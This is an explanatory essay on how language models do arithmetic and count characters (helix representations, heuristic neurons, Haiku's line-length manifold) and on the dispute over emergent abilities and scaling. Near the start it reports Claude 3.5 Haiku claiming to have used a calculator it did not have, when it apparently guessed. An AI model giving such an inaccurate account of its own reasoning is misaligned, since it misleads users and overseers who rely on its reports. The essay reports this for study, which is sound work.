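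Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It can produce a good explanation by imitating the many explanations of carrying in its training text. Training adjusts the addition features only to make the sums correct, and nothing in that process requires the explanation to match what those features do.

A graph leaves out part of the computation, so it can't completely rule out a carrying step. This is also a single example from a small model. A model's description of its own reasoning can also be accurate. When Haiku wrote out its reasoning for a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it taking the square root of 64. But on a problem that needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph suggested that it had guessed.

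### Numbers on a helix

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inspect Haiku's weights, so most of them study addition in open models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines three, each with 6 to 8 billion weights. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

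They first looked at the activations for single numbers in GPT-J. Part of each activation grew steadily with the number, and other parts rose and fell in waves that repeated every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. They therefore modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted combination of these terms:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair of waves places the numbers on a circle, and a circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. This helix has four circles that share one line, so it has nine terms, two for each circle and one for the line.

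Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as the small network that learned modular addition does. On the circle with T = 10, each number is 36 degrees further round than the last. Ignoring full turns, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324, and these add up to 180, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with T = 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, and the angles 129.6 and 212.4 add up to 342, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are so close on the T = 100 circle that a little noise would make the model confuse 95 with 94. They are far apart on the T = 10 circle, but there 85 and 95 share a position. Using both circles resolves both ambiguities, much as Haiku's two paths do.

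To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it sums such as 12 + 59, replaced the activation at "12" with the values that the formula gives for 36, and measured how much the score for 95, the answer to 36 + 59, rose. At the best layer, the formula raised the score by 7.21 on average, 86 per cent of the 8.34 rise from inserting the real activation. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect, so the formula can't fit just any arrangement of the numbers.

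GPT-J has 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers convert it into scores for possible answers. When the researchers kept 4,587 neurons, about 1 per cent of the total, and set the rest to their averages, the model still completed 80 per cent of the sums. When they replaced the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves, roughly 75 per cent of the performance remained.

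Even so, the researchers could not find the step that multiplies the waves together to combine two helices into one. The helix also does worse on some tasks other than addition. For integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, it restored less of the answer than a generic summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions. The models may therefore represent something about numbers that the helix does not capture.

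### A collection of heuristics

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models and concluded that each model uses a "bag of heuristics", a large set of simple rules that each make the correct answer slightly more likely.

One example is 226 − 68. A neuron in Llama 3 8B is strongly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons might respond to an even first number, or to results that leave a certain remainder when divided by a given number. No single neuron is enough to determine the answer, but more of them raise the score of 158 than of any other number.

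To find the neurons, the researchers first swapped activations between different sums to see which attention heads and MLP layers mattered. With everything else set to its average, these components kept 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. The researchers then found that about 200 neurons in each of the 16 middle and late layers were enough for correct answers. An automatic procedure compared the sums that activated each neuron with the sums that fitted each rule on the researchers' list, and matched 91 per cent of the neurons to at least one rule.

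When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on sums that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy fell less on sums that did not fit the rule. Other rules still supported the right answer, so accuracy did not fall to zero. In Pythia-6.9B, accuracy fell close to zero when the researchers switched off 25 neurons per layer, chosen only from the rules that applied to a given sum.

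Sums that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than sums it got right, but those neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score. The model's mistakes therefore did not come from a shortage of rules.

| | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Nikankin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B |
| Main task | Adding numbers from 0 to 99 | Four operations, on numbers up to about 1,000 in Llama 3 8B |
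| Main intervention | Replace activations with values from a formula | Switch off neurons that follow a rule |
| Share explained | 86% of the effect of the real activation; about 75% of the key neurons' performance | 96% of performance from the selected components; 91% of key neurons match a rule |

The percentages measure different things, so comparing them can't show which account is better. The accounts also overlap. A neuron that takes a helix as input computes a weighted sum of its waves and applies a nonlinear function to the result. If the strongest wave has a period of 2, the neuron will respond to even numbers. If the period is 10, it will respond to numbers with certain last digits. A slow wave combined with the straight line can make it respond to a range of numbers. Nikankin's list includes these kinds of rule, so the same neuron could count as evidence for both accounts. Nikankin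 and colleagues accept that models use wave-like features for addition, but call this a partial view.

The accounts disagree mainly about how the neurons work together. In one, many independent rules each add support for certain answers. In the other, the model first builds a representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it. The best evidence for this intermediate step is that, at some layers of GPT-J, a helix described by nine terms computed from a + b restored the answer better than a 27-dimensional summary of the activations. But Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find the mechanism that builds the helix, so it could be a set of independent rules. They also say that rotation may be only one of several methods in use, and their evidence for it was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) has since reported that Llama 3.1 8B has a general-purpose addition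 module that works on circular representations of numbers.

### Why multiplication is harder to learn

A transformer can fail to learn a method that it is able to carry out, such as long multiplication. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. After ordinary training on questions and answers, it got about 81 per cent of individual digits right but fewer than 1 per cent of whole products. A 12-layer model did no better.

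The same two-layer design reached 100 per cent with a different training method. At first each example included the working, and the researchers removed a few tokens of it after every pass through the data. By the end, the model received only the question and gave the answer directly.

The middle digits are the hard ones. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at zero, each digit of the product comes from a running total:

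total at place k = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from place k − 1

In long multiplication, each position has a total, which is the sum of the digit products for that position and the carry from the previous one. The last digit of this total is the digit of the answer, and the rest is the next carry. For 8331 × 5015, the units digit depends only on 1 × 5. The thousands digit depends on four products, 1 × 5, 3 × 0, 3 × 1 and 8 × 5, which add up to 48. Adding a carry of 1, which itself depends on the earlier products, makes 49, so the digit is 9 and the next carry is 4.

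The model with ordinary training wrote the answer from right to left. It quickly learned the first two digits it wrote and the last one, and later learned the third. It never improved on the other four, even after they became the only remaining source of error. In the successful model, first-layer attention heads gathered pairs of digits and stored their products at earlier token positions, and the second layer collected the products it needed. Bai and colleagues could read the running total much more accurately from this model's activations than from the ordinarily trained model's. The successful model also represented digits in a regular pattern, as the corners of two pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd.

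They then used this explanation to fix the failure. They added a second objective to ordinary training, which was to predict the running total at each digit, and the two-layer model reached 99 per cent. This is good evidence that the failed model was large enough but lacked the running total. It doesn't show that larger models must fail, and Bai and colleagues cite a 2-billion-weight model that reached 95 per cent.

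*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication is hard to learn because the digits are written in a row. If the products of digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step depends only on its neighbours, and a network with 321 weights can learn the task. The grid may be the better way to build a multiplier, but language models read text as a row of tokens.

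### Counting characters in a line

Models also track quantities that never appear as numbers in the text. Old emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. It receives the text as tokens, which don't come with their lengths in characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first appeared online in October 2025) explains much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

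In one example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", but with its space it would bring the line to 51, so the model predicts a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, so the model writes it. On test texts with line widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku broke lines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

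The attribution graph showed features that track the position in the line. The researchers found ten of them, with wider ranges at higher counts. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. To see what the features had in common, the researchers averaged the residual stream after the second layer for every count from 1 to 150. The 150 average vectors lay along a single twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among them. Mathematicians call a curve or smooth surface of this kind a manifold. Each of the ten features covers a stretch of the curve, and the two or three that are active at any time show roughly where the current count lies on it.

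Attention heads in the first two layers build the curve. Each roughly estimates the character count by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by an average length of about four characters, then corrects for longer or shorter tokens. Five heads in the first layer account for 93 per cent of the variation in the count, and eleven heads across both layers account for 97 per cent.

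### Why a curve works better than a line

A weighted sum of the activations predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. This fit doesn't show that the model uses the simpler design of storing the count only along one direction in the residual stream, with the vector extending further along it as the count grows.

If a model represented character counts as points along a line, it would need a minimum gap between neighbouring counts to tell 42 from 43 despite noise, and 150 such gaps would make the vectors for high counts very long. Transformers also rescale vectors to a standard length before each layer uses them, which would squeeze the high counts together. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would avoid both problems but take up 150 dimensions. If the counts lie on a curve that bends through six dimensions, their vectors can all have similar lengths while neighbouring counts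 stay distinguishable.

The other problem is comparison. An attention head compares two vectors with a dot product, and the dot product of two positions on a line is just the product of the two numbers. On a circle it is the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when they match. Suppose that both the count and the line width lie on a circle, at 2 degrees per character, and that a head turns the count by a further 10 degrees. Its dot product is then largest when exactly five characters remain:

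| Count | Line width | Characters left | Dot product on a line | Dot product on the rotated circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 2,250 | 1.00 |
| 75 | 80 | 5 | 6,000 | 1.00 |
| 45 | 80 | 35 | 3,600 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 1,600 | −0.34 |

Any threshold between 0.50 and 1 on the circle separates the first two rows from the others, which no threshold on the line can do. A single slow circle is imprecise, though, because ten remaining characters would still give 0.98. A faster circle gives a sharper peak, but the peak repeats. Extra dimensions let the model combine slow and fast circles, which produces a sharp main peak with small false peaks on either side. Gurnee and colleagues found these false peaks in Haiku and showed that they arise whenever one packs many vectors into a few dimensions while keeping only neighbours similar.

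Haiku's attention heads perform such a rotation. In the residual stream, the vectors for a character count and for the equal line width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After multiplication by one head's query and key matrices, the vector for a count has a cosine near 1 with the vector for a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width. On its own, this head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Other heads rotate by different amounts, and their outputs add up to a usable estimate of the characters remaining across the whole range.

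Finally, the model compares the space left with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues tested this boundary on real text by comparing places that needed a line break with places that did not. In 91 per cent of pairs, it ranked the place that needed a break higher.

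### Testing the curve

When the researchers removed the dimensions that hold the curve, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. In the aluminium example, they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Replacing only the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

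The researchers also used the mechanism to construct an illusion. The counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in listings of changes to computer code they also attend to "@@", which marks a place where a count might restart. This gave the researchers a reason to try "@@" that they would not have had from knowing only that Haiku is good at breaking lines. When they inserted it into the aluminium text without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Of 180 two-character insertions, most had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction came mainly from code, and insertions that drew more of the heads' attention tended to be more disruptive.

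Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the model determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length, or how it handles words of several tokens. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) suggests that a helix describes only part of such a curve. One fixed helix, fitted to another model's character counts, accounted for 18 per cent of the variation between 20 and 300 characters. The researchers also trained small additions to that model. The average error in its line breaks was 4.6 characters after training on line-breaking itself, 7.3 after training to place counts on an ideal helix, and 8.4 after training to place them on an evenly spaced line.

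### Whether a feature is still a direction

Character counts and the numbers in GPT-J don't fit the simple form of the linear representation hypothesis, because the vector that represents them turns as the value changes and doesn't only extend along one direction. Kantamneni and Tegmark take their helix as evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argued earlier that the arrangement of features, such as the circle formed by the days of the week, contains information that superposition leaves out, and that a new theory might replace superposition.

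Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (May 2026) makes the fullest case for curved representations. Its examples include months, years and colours, and its main demonstration is a small network that predicts the next picture of a car in a valley. The network's vectors for the car's possible positions lie along a curve. When the researchers moved a vector along the curve, the predicted car rolled smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the pictures became garbled or the car jumped to a different place. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and Kowal, 2026) extended the comparison to further tasks, and following the curve again changed behaviour more cleanly.

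In another example from Goodfire, a curve in a language model arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder split the curve into 23 features with labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "Human evolutionary history", and nobody would guess from the labels that the curve represents rhyme. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* still calls features based on directions a useful tool, and it reassembles curves from groups of them.

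One reply is that curves extend the older idea and keep most of it. Gurnee and colleagues describe an ordinary feature as a ray, a single direction that a vector can follow for any distance. A curved feature is then a family of rays, one for each point on the curve, and its strength is still the length of the vector. The network still adds features and reads them with dot products. Even Goodfire notes that some definitions of "linear" allow curved geometry. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, by Yocum, Allen and colleagues, likewise extends the standard linear method of reading features to features that take a value at every point of a manifold.

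This reply is convincing for Haiku's character count, because ten ordinary features reproduce the curve closely. But the broader definition predicts less. The original hypothesis implied that doubling a property's vector would double the property, and that the midpoint between two values would be a sensible value in between. This may still work for a yes-or-no property such as "this text is in French", but for a count or a position the midpoint can lie off the curve, as it did for the garbled car.

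Researchers also have to find the curves. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line-breaking using probes for a single direction instead of features, and made little progress because they didn't know which quantities the model tracked. The ten features led them to the curve, which gave a much simpler explanation than the features had. They could draw the curve because they could count the characters and sort the activations by that count. Sorting activations is much harder for a concept with no obvious scale.

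## Three-digit addition and abilities that appear with scale

A language model's accuracy at addition depends heavily on its size. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes for the paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), and asked each version questions such as "What is 556 plus 497?" *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) later highlighted the results for three-digit addition. Models with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. A model with 13 billion weights got 8 per cent right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80 per cent.

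The jump was surprising because a model's overall loss on text is highly predictable. It falls along smooth curves, called scaling laws, as developers increase the number of weights, the amount of text and the computing power together. Ganguli and colleagues compare this contrast to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. They found a similar jump in Gopher, a DeepMind model, on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Versions with under 6 billion weights scored below 30 per cent, and the version with 280 billion scored 60 per cent.

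Wei, Tay and colleagues named such jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of the paper's dozens of examples is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on this test at any size, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights and much the same design, later beat chance.

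### The scoring objection

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer such as 1,053 right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴.

| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
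|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 81% |

A model that improves steadily, digit by digit, will look as if it can't add at all and then suddenly can. The size of the test matters too. A model that gets 0.01 per cent of sums right would most likely get none right on a test of 1,000, and researchers would conclude that it can't add.

Schaeffer and his co-authors connect this to scaling laws by assuming that the loss per token falls as a power of the model's size:

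accuracy = exp(−L(N/c)^α)

N is the number of weights, L is the number of tokens in the answer, and c and α are constants for a family of models, with α below zero. GPT-3's results fit this formula fairly well. According to the formula, minus the natural logarithm of the accuracy should fall as a power of N, whatever L is. If the accuracy at 6 billion weights was 1 per cent, that quantity fell from 4.6 to 2.5 at 13 billion. Extending the same power law to 175 billion gives 0.34, or an accuracy of 72 per cent. If the accuracy at 6 billion was instead 0.5 per cent, the forecast becomes 81 per cent. This calculation was made in hindsight and rests on three data points, but it shows that a smooth law could have produced the whole jump to 80 per cent.

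Schaeffer and colleagues also tested models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, and scored the same outputs in two ways. As the models got larger, accuracy on whole answers jumped, while the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct an answer fell smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. Of the emergent abilities Wei had listed from a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92 per cent appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image networks, for example by giving credit only when a network classified every picture in a set correctly.

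*The Shape of Addition* (2026) gives a more recent example of the same effect. Researchers corrected some of a model's digits while it was writing its answers. From the worst setting to the best, its accuracy rose from 87.3 to 89.7 per cent on single digits and from 23.2 to 33.0 per cent on whole answers.

The p⁴ calculation is a simplification. A single GPT-3 token can contain several digits, and errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because a wrong carry can spoil neighbouring digits. They also say that their paper does not rule out real emergent abilities.

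### Replies to the objection

Wei and colleagues had already warned in their paper that all-or-nothing scoring of long answers could make steady progress look like a jump. But they pointed out that many of their examples were classification tasks, in which the model gives one short answer rather than a string of digits that must all be correct.

Multiple-choice scoring can still create a jump. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the three wrong ones equal probability. If the right option's probability rises from 0.24 to 0.26, it overtakes the others, and the score goes from 0 to 1. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

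This does not always happen. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues tracked models' performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, during training. Performance stayed at chance until the loss on general text fell below a certain value, then improved. They saw the same turning point in accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, so the choice of metric can't be the whole explanation on those two tests.

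A smoother measure of ability can also be a worse one. For example, an answer to 556 plus 497 with three of its four digits correct is of little use to someone who needs the sum. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) looked at a task in which models unscramble words. The number of wrong tokens was similar for easy and hard questions, and it was only weakly related to whether the model found the word.

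Some tasks have a threshold that no change of scoring can remove. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim, but Schaeffer and colleagues had not denied that such thresholds exist, and the result doesn't show that GPT-3 crossed one when it learned to add.

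A model's behaviour can change in kind even when its loss improves smoothly. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes a test in which researchers asked models from the GPT-3 family for the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest models gave almost no probability to either correct answer. Mid-sized models favoured George Washington for both questions, as if they were responding to "president" but not to "second". Only the largest models got both right. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly throughout, but it would be strange to call the mid-sized models slightly worse versions of the largest, because they made a recognisable mistake that the largest did not.

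The scoring objection largely succeeds for three-digit addition, because a smooth law fits the figures. It is less successful as a general account of emergent abilities, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes their suddenness as contested.

### Predicting when an ability appears

Schaeffer's explanation works best for abilities that have already appeared. To forecast an ability, researchers need a measurement of weaker models that predicts when stronger ones will have it.

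Du and colleagues propose predicting a model's abilities from its loss on general text instead of its size. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a large one trained on less, and they argue that the two should then have the same abilities. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found roughly this in small transformers that had to recall a sequence from earlier in the input. Larger models learned to do it after fewer training examples, but nearly all the models learned it at about the same loss, with the smallest model an exception in one comparison. The two parts of the task, resuming the sequence and continuing it, had different loss thresholds. Researchers who know a threshold can predict when the next model will reach it, but so far they have found thresholds by observing models that had already crossed them.

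*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) tries to get around this. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task. The researchers fine-tuned models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that weaker models then began to score above chance. With more examples, even weaker models could do so. The researchers fitted a formula to this shift and used it to estimate how good a model has to be to manage the task from a few examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning. Developers can use this method to forecast an ability before they have trained any model that has it, but they have to know which ability they are looking for and have examples of it.

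Chance limits any such forecast. Training starts from random weights, and a number called the seed determines which ones. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same size that differed only in their seeds, and found that on some tasks some models succeeded and others failed, with few in between. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with model size.

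Suppose the chance of success is 10, 40, 70 and 90 per cent at four increasing sizes. If a laboratory trains one model of each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes, and it would report that the ability emerged at the third size. If it trained a hundred models of each size, it would see the success rate rise gradually. Zhao and colleagues also found the split under smooth measures, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain it. They found that the split may begin abruptly, at a size well below the one at which most models succeed. The published results for GPT-3 include only one model of each size, so they can't show how much of the jump between 13 and 175 billion weights was luck.

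*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) connects the luck to when a model learns particular attention patterns. The researchers used ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Within a run, an ability appeared abruptly when the model learned the main attention pattern the task requires. Two runs could have similar average losses even though only one had learned the pattern.

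### Many small skills under a smooth curve

Scaling laws are smooth, but some abilities arrive abruptly. Eric Michaud and colleagues tried to explain both in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that a model learns indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta after Max Planck's packets of energy. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) sums up their other two assumptions, that networks learn the most useful quanta first and that how often a quantum is useful falls as a power law with its rank in that order.

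Suppose a model needs the kth skill on the list with a frequency proportional to 1/k², and incurs the same loss each time it lacks a skill it needs. A model with the first 10 skills still has 5.8 per cent of the original loss, one with the first 100 has 0.60 per cent, and one with the first 1,000 has 0.06 per cent. Every tenfold increase in skills divides the loss by about ten, which gives the straight line on a logarithmic graph that scaling laws describe. Skill number 500 accounts for about one in 400,000 of the times a skill is needed, so learning it would have no noticeable effect on the overall loss, but the model would go from failing to passing a test of that skill alone.

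If the hypothesis is right, there is a gap in the scoring objection. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss on a particular task falls smoothly, and cite scaling laws as one reason to believe it. But those laws describe the average loss over a huge variety of text, which can fall smoothly even if the loss on some tasks does not. A model would need all the quanta a task depends on before it could do the task, and larger models would be more likely to have the full set.

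To look for quanta, Michaud and colleagues grouped a language model's predictions into clusters that seemed to depend on the same skill. Later work has found more direct signs of hidden jumps. Kangaslahti and colleagues split the training loss by groups of examples and saw breakthroughs that the average had hidden, according to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026). *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) follows Schaeffer's call for continuous measurements inside the model and still reports abrupt changes.

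*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model accurately predicts how fast the loss falls as networks grow, but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training. The paper offers alternatives, including a "Domino" model, but doesn't claim that they fully describe scaling either. The hypothesis also doesn't include a list of the skills, so nobody can use it to predict that addition will appear before, say, translation from Persian.

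### Four meanings of "emergent"

People in this dispute use "emergent" to mean at least four things: that an ability is sudden, unpredicted, not trained for, or describable by new high-level variables. GPT-3's addition and the small network that learned to add modulo 113 show that an ability can be emergent in one sense but not in another.

| Meaning of "emergent" | GPT-3's three-digit addition | Addition modulo 113 |
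|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes for whole answers, much less so for single digits | Yes for accuracy on unseen sums, no for the progress measures |
| Unpredicted | Yes, though a smooth law fits afterwards | Yes |
| Not trained for | Partly, since training text contains sums but OpenAI did not set out to teach addition | No, since addition was the only task |
| Describable by new high-level variables | Unknown, because outsiders can't inspect the weights | Yes, by positions on five circles |

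When "emergent" means "unpredicted", it describes what people knew at a certain time. Researchers use it in this sense in "emergent misalignment", their term for bad behaviour that spreads unexpectedly from a narrow kind of training. An ability can stop being emergent in this sense without any change to the model, if someone finds a way to forecast it.

The different meanings of "emergence" are easy to confuse. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts", but his experiments tested whether abilities appear suddenly. They provide little evidence about whether a whole has properties that its parts lack. A gas, for example, has a temperature that its single molecules lack, however gradually someone fills the container.

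### "More Is Different"

Both Wei and Schaeffer refer to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but argued that this does not let scientists work out the rest of science from them. He wrote that large collections of particles behave in new ways at each new scale, and that studying this behaviour takes new concepts and as much creativity as physics at the level below.

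His main example was broken symmetry. The laws that govern a molecule make no practical distinction between left and right. In a very small molecule such as ammonia, the atoms flip so quickly between mirror-image arrangements that its lowest-energy state has no handedness. A sugar molecule is too big to flip this way. It stays left- or right-handed even though the laws favour neither, so a chemist has to know which it is.

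Wei and colleagues use the essay's idea that changes in quantity can lead to changes in quality, which they take from a post by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. In the review *Emergence*, the physicist McKenzie (2025) defines emergence by novelty, meaning that a system has a property its parts don't have, as water is wet though a single water molecule isn't. McKenzie lists other traits associated with emergence, including discontinuity and unpredictability, and says that nobody has established that any of them is necessary or sufficient for novelty. By his definition, even a poor ability to add would be emergent, since no single neuron can add.

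Philosophers also distinguish weak from strong emergence. Mark Bedau defined weak emergence in 1997 as "underivability except by simulation". In some cellular automata, grids of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, you can find out what the grid will look like after a million steps only by running all of them. A property is strongly emergent, as consciousness is usually proposed to be, if nobody could derive it even with complete knowledge of the parts and unlimited computing power.

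A language model's outputs can't be strongly emergent, because anyone with the weights can derive each output probability by doing the same arithmetic the model does. It is still an open question whether a shorter calculation could predict the outputs.

### Emergence as a shorter description

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that most talk of emergence in language models has nothing to do with emergence as other sciences understand it. In their view, a system has emergent properties when a few high-level variables are enough to predict its behavior, so that people can ignore the microscopic details. They call this coarse-graining. For example, engineers who study a flowing liquid work with pressure and total mass, and don't track the position and momentum of every molecule. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be sudden. Krakauer and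 colleagues also read Anderson this way, taking his "different" to mean new variables with their own rules.

They say that the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

1. Scaling: as a system gains more parts, it takes on a new internal organisation that has a short description.
2. Criticality: a rapid or discontinuous change, such as a phase transition, brings about such an organisation.
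3. Compression: the system makes use of compressed internal representations.
4. Novel bases: the system finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
5. Generalisation: abilities that the system gained from one task help it with different ones.

A jump in a benchmark score is not enough to meet the second condition. When water freezes, a change in one quantity, temperature, makes the molecules rearrange. In a language model, "scale" covers billions of weights and a vast amount of text, and a higher score doesn't show that anything inside the model has reorganised. A computer program can also improve abruptly when somebody writes the last line it needs to work, but nobody would call that emergence.

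Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of system. In "knowledge-out" systems, complicated behaviour emerges from many simple parts following simple rules. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage when squeezed, although nothing designed or selected it to do so. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, much of the structure comes from a complicated environment, and learning or evolution adjusts each part. Emergence can still occur in these systems, as when ants follow a local rule for leaving chemical trails and the colony as a whole finds food efficiently. But because the training text might have supplied a language model's ability, researchers who claim that the ability is emergent have to show both the high-level variables and the low-level mechanism that produces them.

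This demand is sensible, but they apply it unevenly. They write that an ability is hardly emergent if extensive training has "programmed" it, yet they accept flocking birds as an example of emergence, though evolution shaped the birds over a far longer time. Their answer, that one has to look inside the system, seems better than a rule about where the structure came from.

Krakauer and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that relatively little was known about whether language models contain new bases or manifolds. Research on the internals of models has produced some good candidates. In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues described a curve in six dimensions that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to represent the number of characters in a line. Later layers use the curve, so it meets the compression condition, and arguably the novel-bases condition, for one narrow ability.

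The authors also distinguish intelligence from capability. A calculator is very capable at arithmetic, but it can't draw an analogy between one of its methods and another. They define intelligence as solving a wide range of problems quickly and with little effort by reusing a few compact ideas, as physicists do when they apply the inverse square law to gravity, light and sound. They summarise emergence as "more is different" and intelligence as "less is more", and they consider emergent intelligence unproven in language models.

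One example from Krakauer and colleagues is an experiment in which humans and monkeys learned associations between symbols that depended on a hidden context. Both could learn by trial and error, and their brain activity then took on a similar structure. Humans who received a verbal explanation formed that structure within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown that instruction can change a language model in this way. Models already follow written instructions at once, so a test would have to check whether an instruction reorganises their internal representations in a comparable way.

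Krakauer and colleagues also cite the huge causal graphs in Lindsey's study of Haiku as a sign that language models work in a roundabout way. The graphs are weaker evidence than they seem, because their size depends partly on the units researchers choose to draw them in. But higher benchmark scores wouldn't refute Krakauer and colleagues, because their standard is economy. A model could outperform every mathematician and still fail that standard if it used a separate method for each kind of problem.

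### Emergence as underivability

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, reaches the opposite conclusion about capabilities. He agrees that emergence is poorly defined by jumps on graphs or the steepness of a curve. He points out that if developers had built only large models, nobody would have seen small ones fail, and the same abilities would not count as emergent under Wei's definition.

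His own argument is that neural networks are too complex for their abilities to be derived analytically from the behaviour of individual neurons. Each neuron does simple arithmetic, but neurons are nonlinear and very numerous. He cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one starting weight by about one part in ten billion can affect the trained network as much as replacing all the starting weights. On his account, one learns what a network will be able to do by training it. He likens this to Bedau's cellular automata and concludes that the abilities of neural networks are emergent in the same way as those of other complex systems in nature.

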